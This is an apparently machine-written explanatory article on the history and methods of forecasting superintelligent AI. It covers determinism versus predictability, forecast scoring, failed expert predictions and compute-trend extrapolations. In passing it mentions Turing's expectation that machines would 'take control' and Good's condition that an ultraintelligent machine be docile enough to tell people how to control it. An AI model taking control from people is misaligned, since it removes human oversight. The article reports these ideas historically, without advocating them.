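# Forecasts of Superintelligent AI and What They Assume About Predictability

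## Determinism, predictability and the three questions

Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Since 1950, mathematicians, computer scientists, inventors and philosophers have predicted that machines will reach human intelligence and then pass it, and many have given a date. Early forecasters relied mostly on their own judgement. Later ones extended growth curves, modelled the supply of computing power, surveyed researchers or ran prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes.

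Forecasts of superintelligent AI can seem to assume that the universe is deterministic and that a powerful enough computer could predict its future. If that assumption is false, three questions need separate answers: whether anyone can foresee such an AI, whether anyone can build one, and whether it would be far less powerful than forecasters suppose.

### Superintelligence and human-level AI

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) cites him for a version that covers "virtually all domains of interest". The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes a looser version, in which minds outperform the best human minds across "many very general cognitive domains", and adds that Bostrom concedes it is vague. Wilks explains that the breadth matters because computers have long beaten people in narrow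 domains such as arithmetic and chess.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, uses a higher standard and compares the machine with whole organisations. It describes a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and that finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time. The report limits the experts to the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and let it do the work.

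Human-level AI is a system that matches people across most cognitive work. Many authors call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), and some surveys use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but definitions of these terms vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), collects eight definitions. The one in OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work. Others require a machine to match the best human professionals, automate AI research, or have the mental versatility of a well-educated adult. The report itself describes HLMI both as machines that outperform humans at every task and as machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person. A machine could easily meet the second standard but not the first.

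*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this its central complaint, arguing that a single system can count as AGI or not depending on which test is used. Genewein and colleagues see no need for a sharp line, because they treat intelligence as a continuum, measured in principle by average performance over all tasks a computer can represent. That is reasonable for discussing how machines might improve, but much less helpful for deciding whether a forecast came true.

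Targets that sound alike can produce very different forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues report, the median date for an even chance of HLMI was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Forecasters also disagree about which moment counts: when a capable system first exists in a laboratory, when businesses use it widely, or when its effects show up in wages and output. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Platforms that collect public forecasts avoid this ambiguity by setting concrete, checkable criteria. These criteria narrow the target, which usually makes it easier to meet, so Sarma and colleagues suspect that the platforms' dates are too early for anyone with a broader notion of AGI.

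### Laplace's demon

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave determinism its best-known form in 1814. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902), he asks the reader to imagine an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and that can analyse all these data. For such an intelligence, he writes, "nothing would be uncertain". Later writers named it Laplace's demon.

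The passage conflates a claim about the world with a claim about a knower. The first, determinism, is that the world's present state and the laws of nature together fix everything that comes after. The second is that some intellect, given all the facts, could compute what comes after. This second claim is about predictability, which is always a matter of degree and always depends on the predictor's data and computing power.

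Laplace's example of a comet shows that an event can be determined by laws even when nobody can predict it. The comet followed the same laws throughout, but in 1456 people across Europe feared it as a sign of heavenly anger. By 1759, four revolutions later, astronomers had learned enough to calculate the date of its return and were waiting for it.

The philosopher Carl Hoefer's *Causal Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines determinism without reference to an observer. Determinism holds if, given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes the way they go thereafter. Hoefer concludes that for humans and other finite agents, determinism and predictability are "simply not logically connected at all". He adds that even an infinite intelligence could not have the computing power to work out the actual future of a world like ours if it were part of that world.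 This matters when comparing Laplace's demon with a superintelligence, which would be a physical machine inside the world.

A fixed process can be unpredictable. One example starts with a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops any whole part, and repeats. The starting number determines the entire sequence, but each step doubles any error in an observer's estimate. After 33 steps, an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ grows to 2³³ × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 0.86. An error that large covers most of the available range, so the forecast is worthless. Measuring the starting number to ten more decimal places would extend the forecast by only about 33 steps. Physicists call this sensitivity chaos, and it also occurs in the weather.

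Radioactivity shows the reverse. On the standard reading of quantum theory, nothing in an iodine-131 atom's present state fixes when it will decay, and no physicist can pick out the atoms that will decay first. Yet out of a million such atoms, about 500,000 will be left after one half-life (about eight days), and in roughly 95% of samples the count will be within 1,000 of that figure. The forecast of the total stays the same even if some hidden mechanism does fix each decay.

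The astrophysicist Gustavo Romero (2011) draws a similar line in *Philosophical problems of space-time theories*. He argues that predictability is a property of our theories about the world, not of the world itself, and he traces the confusion of the two to Laplace. That charge is only partly fair, because although Laplace thought the path of a single molecule of air is as certain as the orbit of a planet, he also wrote that the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he had imagined. He put the passage near the start of a book on probability, which people need because they lack such an intelligence.

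### Kinds of forecast, and how to score them

A point forecast names a single outcome. The mathematician Alexis Clairaut made one for the comet. After calculating the pull of Jupiter and Saturn, he put its closest approach to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. Laplace counted this as a success, although the comet rounded the sun in mid-March. Meteorologists, including the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, call a forecast without probabilities "deterministic". The word describes the form of the forecast, and a meteorologist who issues one takes no position on whether nature is deterministic.

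A probabilistic forecast, such as "an even chance of HLMI by 2047", assigns chances to outcomes without implying that the future is open. Laplace illustrates this with three urns, one holding only black balls and the other two only white. Someone who knows no more than this should give a ball from urn C one chance in three of being black. That chance should rise to one in two when the person learns that urn A holds white balls, and to certainty when they learn that B does too, even though the contents of C never change. For Laplace, probability is relative partly to our ignorance and partly to our knowledge, so a determinist can use it as freely as anyone.

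A conditional forecast holds only if a stated condition is met. For example, Genewein and colleagues forecast that if the past decade's trends in hardware, investment and algorithms continue for another decade, effective computing power (raw computing power adjusted for more efficient algorithms) will grow about ten-billion-fold. The forecast leaves open whether the trends will continue. Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts in this form. Officials who are given only a 20 percent chance of some event learn little about whether anything they do would change it, but they might learn more from forecasts that assume different investment levels or diplomatic agreements.

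The standard way to mark probabilistic forecasts comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was looking for a score that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed. For a yes-or-no question, the modern Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. A 70 percent forecast of rain therefore earns:

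(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains, and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

The forecaster's final score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

Overstating confidence worsens a forecaster's average score. If it does rain on 70 percent of such days, the forecaster who says 70 percent will average 0.21, and the one who rounds up to certainty will average 0.30. Brier warned that anyone who hoped to beat the system with unjustified zeros and ones was "fooling nobody but himself". His formula adds the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice the modern ones. On that scale, the ten rain forecasts he printed as an example scored 0.19. A forecaster who had said 30 percent every time, which was how often it rained, would have scored 0.42. This comparison is as important as the score because it shows whether a forecaster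 can tell one day from another or only knows how often it rains.

Forecasts of superintelligence are hard to score this way. The score requires a clear yes or no, which is hard to give when definitions compete. It also requires many questions, but superintelligence will arrive for the first time only once, if at all. Someone who gives it a 10 percent chance by 2030 will score 0.01 if it doesn't arrive by then and 0.81 if it does, and neither score alone is much evidence of how good their judgement was. A conditional forecast also can't be scored in the ordinary way if its condition is never met. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses and recommend tournaments on nearer milestones, which would at least produce some results to check.

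### Where a premise about predictability could enter

Determinism might matter to forecasters trying to predict the arrival of superintelligence, to engineers trying to reproduce the mind's abilities, and to the finished machine as it pursues its goals.

Can the forecaster foresee the arrival? This requires predicting what laboratories, investors and governments will jointly produce over years or decades. As with the iodine, a forecaster may not need to predict any single event if the total behaves regularly. Whether AI progress is regular enough is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Genewein and colleagues write that "the future is unpredictable", yet they consider the growth of computing power fairly tractable to predict because it has been steady for a decade or longer. They find it harder to predict how much ability a given amount of computing power will yield.

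Engineers who try to build a machine with human abilities seem to presuppose that the mind is itself some sort of machine. Genewein and colleagues adopt a version of this premise when they assume that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources. They call the assumption widely accepted but disputed by some, and name the physicist Roger Penrose, who has proposed that consciousness may depend on new physics that no computer could reproduce. That dispute is about computability, which is different from determinism and predictability. A computer can run a program that includes random draws, and programmers often cannot tell what a program will do until they run it. Engineers might also match what minds do without copying how minds do it.

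A superintelligence whose power lay in computing the consequences of every action far ahead would need a world predictable enough to allow this. Genewein and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, because incomplete knowledge and measurements of finite precision would limit what it could predict and control. Where it could not simulate the weather, a living body, an economy or a society accurately enough, it would have to experiment and wait for the result. Even AIXI, the idealised agent they use as the theoretical ceiling on machine intelligence, starts without knowing how its environment works, spreads probabilities over every computable possibility, and revises them as observations come in. In this respect it is not much like Laplace's demon. Genewein and colleagues admit, though, that these general limits do not settle whether a superintelligence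 could do some particular thing, such as cure ageing.

The three questions may have different answers. The brain could turn out to be fully computable even if nobody can predict to within thirty years when a machine will match it. A superintelligence could arrive in the year someone forecast and still be unable to predict the weather a few months ahead. It might not need to predict that far ahead if it could predict a little better than its rivals and correct its mistakes faster.

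## Forecasts by individual judgement, 1950 to 2012

Between 1950 and 2012, many of the people who predicted when human-level AI would arrive relied on judgement. They looked at what machines could do, estimated what was missing, and guessed how long the rest would take. Enough of the predicted dates have passed to assess how well this worked.

### Turing's forecast for the year 2000

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the first careful forecast in 1950. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing believed that "in about fifty years' time" computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying them correctly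 after five minutes. He also expected that by the end of the century people would talk of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

Turing's forecast was easier to test than most later ones because he named the task, the judge, the time allowed, the pass mark and the date. He admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". He thought the only satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and running the experiment.

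He did have a rough estimate of the work involved. He guessed that the game would need no more than 10⁹ digits of storage, about half the content of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He was writing about 1,000 digits of program a day, so the job would take:

10⁹ digits ÷ 1,000 digits a day = 1,000,000 working days.

Sixty programmers could finish the program in fifty years if they worked about 333 days a year and threw nothing away. Turing wanted a faster method and suggested writing a much simpler program that resembled a child's mind, then teaching it.

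No machine passed Turing's test in 2000. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute games in which an interrogator tried to tell a person from a machine. When the machine was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, told to adopt a persona, interrogators correctly identified the person only 27 percent of the time. Turing's date was about 25 years too early. His storage estimate was further off, at least for the systems engineers built. Meta's Llama 3.1, which also beat his pass mark in that experiment, has 405 billion parameters and takes up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each, thousands of times what he allowed. He came closest on the method, since both systems learned from examples.

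In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, Turing expected that once machines had begun to think, they would quickly overtake people and at some stage "take control". He gave no date or test for this, so nobody can score the forecast.

### Ten years, twenty years, a generation

On 14 November 1957 the social scientist Herbert Simon addressed a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the talk with the computer scientist Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted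 that, within the same period, most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

By 1967 no computer was close to the chess title. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, an online list of missed dates, counts as taking forty years instead of the predicted ten. The predicted theorem took almost as long. In 1996 an automated prover settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question open since the 1930s, though mathematicians could argue about its importance. The predictions about music and psychology are harder to date, because neither critics nor psychologists ever reached a collective verdict.

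In the same talk, Simon made the broader claim that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He didn't specify how far off that future was. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) notes that he and Newell conceded that computers had so far dealt mainly with well-structured problems. The broader claim therefore depended on progress with all the other kinds of problems.

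In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Lists of failed forecasts often date this to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early predictions to their original publications for the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, and thinks critics make too much of Simon's sentence. In the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in face-to-face service and in work that required flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment. This is only a partial defence, because people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even when machines are able to do all of them. Simon made no exceptions to what machines would be technically able to do, and in 1980 they could do very little of the work that people could.

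Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, was more tentative at first, saying in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his listeners' lifetime and his own. He was 33 at the time, and this had not happened when he died in 2016. In 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved, but thirty years later no machine could hold an ordinary conversation.

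Minsky may not have made the forecast he is most famous for. In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". According to Darrach, other researchers thought this too hopeful and said it would take fifteen years. Minsky denied the quotation, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called it "made up". Muehlhauser finds good reasons to distrust the article. Darrach misspelled the name of the article's robot, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and suggested that a machine that could barely get down a straight corridor might explore the moon for months. A colleague of Minsky's also complained of imaginary quotations. Minsky recalled sharing a colleague's estimate of four to four hundred years, but this is also hard to confirm, because Muehlhauser found no record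 of him using the line before 1981. The *Life* quotation is poor evidence of what Minsky believed, although people still cite it as a typical failed forecast.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, forecast superintelligence itself, which he called an ultraintelligent machine. Muehlhauser lists his successive forecasts. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until about 1972 to 1989, provided that people managed it within a century at all, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year of the explosive growth that would follow, at a cost of between about $50 million and $5 billion. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.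 By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years. His central date had moved sixteen years later since 1962, twice the time that had passed. Nobody had built such a machine by 2004, the end of his last range.

His argument for what would happen next has outlasted the dates. In the 1965 version he defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than any person could. Those machines would design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

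The claim about design ability follows from the definition, but it concerns only what is possible and doesn't establish that anyone can build the first machine. The next inference is less secure, because a machine could be a better designer than any person and still be unable to design anything better than itself. Even if it can, improvement may level off. If the first redesign raises a machine's ability by 10 percent, the next by 5 percent, the next by 2.5 percent, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. If every redesign adds 10 percent, ability doubles about every seven redesigns without limit. The only reason Good gave for expecting steady gains rather than shrinking ones was that a better designer should find better designs.

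The word "explosion" also implies speed, which the argument doesn't support. A round of redesign might take a week, or ten years if every new machine needs a new kind of factory. Good's dates came from separate guesses. In 1962 he reasoned that evolution had taken billions of years to produce a baby, but that only a million of those years involved creatures in human form. He concluded that the main difficulty was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A baby's intelligence would then cost many times more but present no great new problem, and "the baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than that.

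The argument does not depend on determinism. It would work just as well for a machine that proposed new designs at random and tested them, as long as it found improvements often enough. If one proposal in a thousand were an improvement, a machine that tested a million would find about a thousand improvements without knowing in advance which proposals they were.

In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, after which the future would be unknowable. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a superintelligence, but his wider range runs until 2030.

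### Forecasts that machines would fail

Confident pessimists also got things wrong. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation requires intuition, which he thought computers could never have, but computers now translate routinely. Muehlhauser, who stopped reading Taube's book after four chapters, found that Taube seemed to call machine learning impossible while admitting that a program had already learned to play checkers.

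In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described a cycle in which early successes led to lofty claims, followed by unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He predicted that the optimism of his own day would also end in disappointment, and it did. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call this work astoundingly prescient. They credit Dreyfus with seeing that computers would struggle with ambiguous language, context, and the unconscious processes people use to recognise objects.

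Dreyfus then went too far by suggesting that computers might be near the limit of their abilities and concluding that researchers could do "nothing directly" towards building intelligent machines. He thought they would eventually have to consider non-digital automata. Armstrong and colleagues point out that digital computers went on to beat everyone at chess, produce understandable translations, and win the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. They still count his remarks on chess in his favour, because he thought decent chess computers were a long way off. That may be generous, since a program called MacHack beat Dreyfus at chess in 1967.

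How badly Dreyfus's prediction failed depends on what he meant by "digital computer". Muehlhauser thinks his criticisms were largely correct, and says Dreyfus often used the term to mean a digital computer running the techniques of the time, in which programmers wrote out symbols and rules by hand. On this reading he was right, because those techniques did stall and the systems that now handle language learned to do so from data. But those systems also run on digital computers, so his literal claim was wrong. Armstrong and colleagues judge him by his 1965 wording and ignore what he later said he had meant. This is the safer rule for scoring any forecaster, because letting people revise their wording would make the optimists look better too.

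It would have been hard to pick Dreyfus as the better forecaster in advance. Armstrong and colleagues compare him with the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. They predicted in their proposal that ten people working for a summer could make a significant advance on problems such as using language, forming concepts, or getting machines to improve themselves. The organisers included Minsky, as well as the designer of an early IBM computer and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Their plan was careful and they had the most relevant experience of anyone alive, while Dreyfus was an outsider with no background in computing. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the proposal would have looked like the most reliable forecast available but was wildly inaccurate.

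Shannon's later expectations fared better. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances from programs that used rules of thumb, but nothing spectacular from simulated networks of nerve cells for a decade or two, unless there was a breakthrough in understanding the brain. He thought that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Simulated networks did not transform the field until the 2010s. He had also guessed in 1961 that a machine good at recognising patterns would spread each function over many components, so that no single part had an easily described job. Today's neural networks are built in much this way. However, Shannon gave few dates, so he had little chance of being badly wrong about timing.

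### How common the optimism was

Muehlhauser asked whether most researchers had shared the hopes expressed in a few famous quotations. He concluded that these hopes peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate them. The great majority of early papers gave no timetable. Sceptics may also have had less reason than enthusiasts to write about the subject.

At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky and his colleague John McCarthy failed to convince John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, of their case. Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" The best numerical evidence of what researchers expected is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. About 27 percent expected machines with adult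 human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later than that. Simon's forecast of twenty years was a minority view by then, but the survey does not show what people thought in 1957.

Researchers became more cautious after that. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs companies could sell that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. Muehlhauser knew of only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. The phrase "AI winter" began as a warning from researchers at a 1984 panel, who feared a collapse if expectations rose too far.

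Muehlhauser also tried to guess what he would have believed at the time. He might have shared the optimism if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours and been mostly around optimists, but he thinks he would have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40 hours of study. He admits that he can't know this, since he already knew what had happened over the following fifty years.

### Scoring 95 predictions

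*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to assess the whole record. It uses a database, compiled by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), of 257 predictions about AI made from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range.

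Armstrong and Sotala expected the forecasts to be poor before they looked at the dates. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters find out the next day, but someone who forecasts human-level AI is predicting an event that has never happened, and may retire before learning the answer. The predicted dates were indeed scattered. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, and there was no sign that forecasters were converging.

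Armstrong and Sotala reported that predicted dates clustered 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. In their count, 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions fell 16 to 25 years ahead. They concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones. Because the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern, Armstrong and Sotala suspected that the newer ones shared the same faults.

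They also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the claim that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just soon enough to save them. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the claim.

Four years later, the comparison between experts and non-experts proved invalid. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public version of the data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* attributes the error to a misread column, which recorded whether a prediction rested on unexplained expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. An AI researcher who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, and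 Good and several others appeared in both groups. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the mistake and attributed it to a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong. The 2014 paper with ÓhÉigeartaigh repeats the finding because it came out before the correction.

AI Impacts, the research group that published the correction, also cleaned the data for its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, survey averages and other doubtful entries, added some missing predictions, and ended with 65. It then grouped the forecasters by the kind of work they did. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for people working specifically on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. For people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists it was 2101, although there were only six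 of them. These differences don't show that any group was more accurate. One reason for doubt, given in AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, is that if the people most hopeful about a field are the ones who enter it, its members will be too optimistic even when each of them reasons honestly.

The cluster remained, but was weaker, after Armstrong re-sorted the predictions into the new groups. The share that fell 10 to 25 years ahead was 54 percent for AGI researchers, 47 percent for futurists, 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for everyone else. Armstrong still saw a clear tendency in every group except the last, though he called the data "incredibly sparse". However, 27 percent in a fifteen-year window is only a weak cluster for the other AI researchers.

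Forecasts could cluster around twenty years ahead without bad faith, though people often suspect forecasters of choosing a date near enough to be exciting and too far off to embarrass them. Someone who thinks that human-level AI, if it hasn't arrived already, has a 3 percent chance of arriving in any given year will always give it a 50 percent chance of arriving within about 23 years. That person could consistently repeat "about twenty years" for decades, but would have learned nothing from the research in that time except that human-level AI had not yet arrived.

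The comparison with failed predictions had a separate flaw, which AI Impacts explains in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. Short predictions fail sooner, so a sample of failures contains too many of them. Suppose that every decade from 1980, three new people predict AI, one in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. Just after 2010, six of their predictions will have failed, and half of those will be ten-year predictions, although only a third of all the predictions were. A match between failed predictions and all predictions would therefore suggest that people's habits had changed. AI Impacts compared forecasts from before and after 2000 directly and found that they looked much alike. The six forecasts made before 1980 were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 64.

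The rejection of the Maes-Garreau law has held up best. In *The Maes-Garreau Law*, AI Impacts reports a correlation of −0.017, practically zero, between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait. The law may still hold for technologies that could save a person from death more directly. The computer scientist Pattie Maes reportedly found that the predictions she collected about uploading minds to computers matched the law strikingly well, but nobody kept her data.

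All these results come from a small and unusual sample. Muehlhauser points out that about 70 percent of the 65 predictions came from the field's founders, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and one set of interviews from 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts also found that people who volunteered a public prediction tended to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. The data are good evidence that confident public forecasts disagreed, but weaker evidence of what most researchers believed.

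### Judging an unsolved problem

Forecasters who rely on intuition must assume they can tell how much work remains on a problem that nobody has solved. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish goals that need only "grind", their term for hard work and money, from goals that need an insight nobody has yet had. Managers can estimate the first kind fairly well.

Turing treated human-like conversation as a matter of routine work in his calculation with the sixty programmers, though he suspected that it would take a better idea. Good used the history of evolution to decide which part of the problem was hard. Armstrong and colleagues think the Dartmouth organisers judged a task's difficulty by the effort it takes people. Computers were already doing mathematics that only highly skilled people could do, so it was natural to suppose that something every child learns, such as understanding a sentence, would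 not be much harder. Understanding sentences turned out to be far harder to program. Dreyfus made the opposite mistake by assuming that nobody would find a way around real obstacles with a digital computer.

Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict. The hypothesis is true or false regardless of chance or anything people do, but in 2012 no mathematician could have said whether a proof was ten years away or two hundred.

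## Forecasts by extending growth curves

Some forecasters have tried to avoid guessing how hard the remaining problem is by measuring something that grows steadily. They choose a quantity, such as the number of calculations per second that $1,000 will buy, and fit a curve to its past values. They then extend the curve to a threshold at which machines should match people, and read off the date. The method still requires a guess about how much computing a mind needs.

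### Computing power and the brain

A quantity grows exponentially if it increases at a rate proportional to its size, so that it always takes the same time to double. The number of components on a computer chip has grown roughly like this since the 1960s, a pattern called Moore's law. If the doubling time stays the same, the wait for any threshold is:

doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value).

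The roboticist Hans Moravec set his threshold by studying the retina, because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take:

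1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He expected the biggest supercomputers to exceed that speed within a decade, but he doubted that anyone would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what a person could do. He instead based his forecast on when that much computing power would cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

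Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue. When it beat Kasparov, its specialized chips did the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because Moravec had no independent reason to choose a thirtieth over a third or a thousandth.

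Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power had also risen a hundredfold since the 1970s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that he started with 10¹² operations a second. For his 1988 book *Mind Children* he scaled up from the retina by counting neurons and got 10¹³. Ten years later he scaled up by volume and got 10¹⁴. His forecast date hardly moved, because computing costs had begun to fall faster in the meantime. In 1988 he expected an affordable machine by about 2020 or 2030, and in 1998 by about 2030.

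In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used Moravec's figure as a lower bound and calculated an upper bound by counting signals between neurons. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal. This comes to 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷. Both bounds assume that a machine can leave out most of a neuron's fine detail, including any chaotic activity.

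In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer did 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. That speed would have to double about 6 times to reach the lower bound and 16 times to reach the upper one. If computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2007 and the upper one between 2014 and 2022. Bostrom's dates, 2004 to 2008 and 2015 to 2024, are slightly later.

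An error in the threshold has little effect on the forecast. If the brain needs ten times as much computing as the forecaster thought, the wait grows by log₂10, or about 3.3 doublings, which take three to five years at Bostrom's rates. Even the thousandfold gap between his two bounds adds only 10 to 15 years. An error in the doubling time matters much more, because it applies to every doubling. If each doubling had taken three years, supercomputers would not have reached the upper bound until about 2045. Bostrom therefore thought that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years.

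The inventor Ray Kurzweil was more confident, and predicted that growth would speed up. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argues that technology evolves by using the tools from each stage to build the next, and that success attracts more money. In his data on 49 calculators and computers, the computing speed that a given sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001. He fitted a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially.

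Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing in about 2023 and enough to match all of humanity in about 2049. His earlier book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) put the first date at around 2020. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, quotes his two best-known forecasts, that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do" and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. Kurzweil calls the second event the Singularity, a term Vinge had used for the arrival of superhuman intelligence.

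Enough time has passed to roughly compare the hardware forecasts with real machines by counting each arithmetic step on a modern chip as one operation.

| Forecast | Operations a second | Machine | Predicted | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, lower bound | 10¹⁴ | Fastest supercomputer | 2004–2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, upper bound | 10¹⁷ | Fastest supercomputer | 2015–2024 | 2018 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Fastest supercomputer | By 2010 | 2013 |
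| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | About $1,000 | 2020s | About 2023 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | About 2023 | Not yet |

The supercomputer forecasts and Moravec's forecast were fairly accurate. Kurzweil's forecast for a $1,000 machine was too high because the doublings slowed down instead of speeding up. In 2023 a leading graphics card cost about $1,600, which is close to $1,000 in 2001 money. It performed about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second at ordinary precision and about 7 × 10¹⁴ at the lowest precision that AI programs use. Those speeds are between five and eight doublings short of Kurzweil's forecast, and a doubling now takes two years or more.

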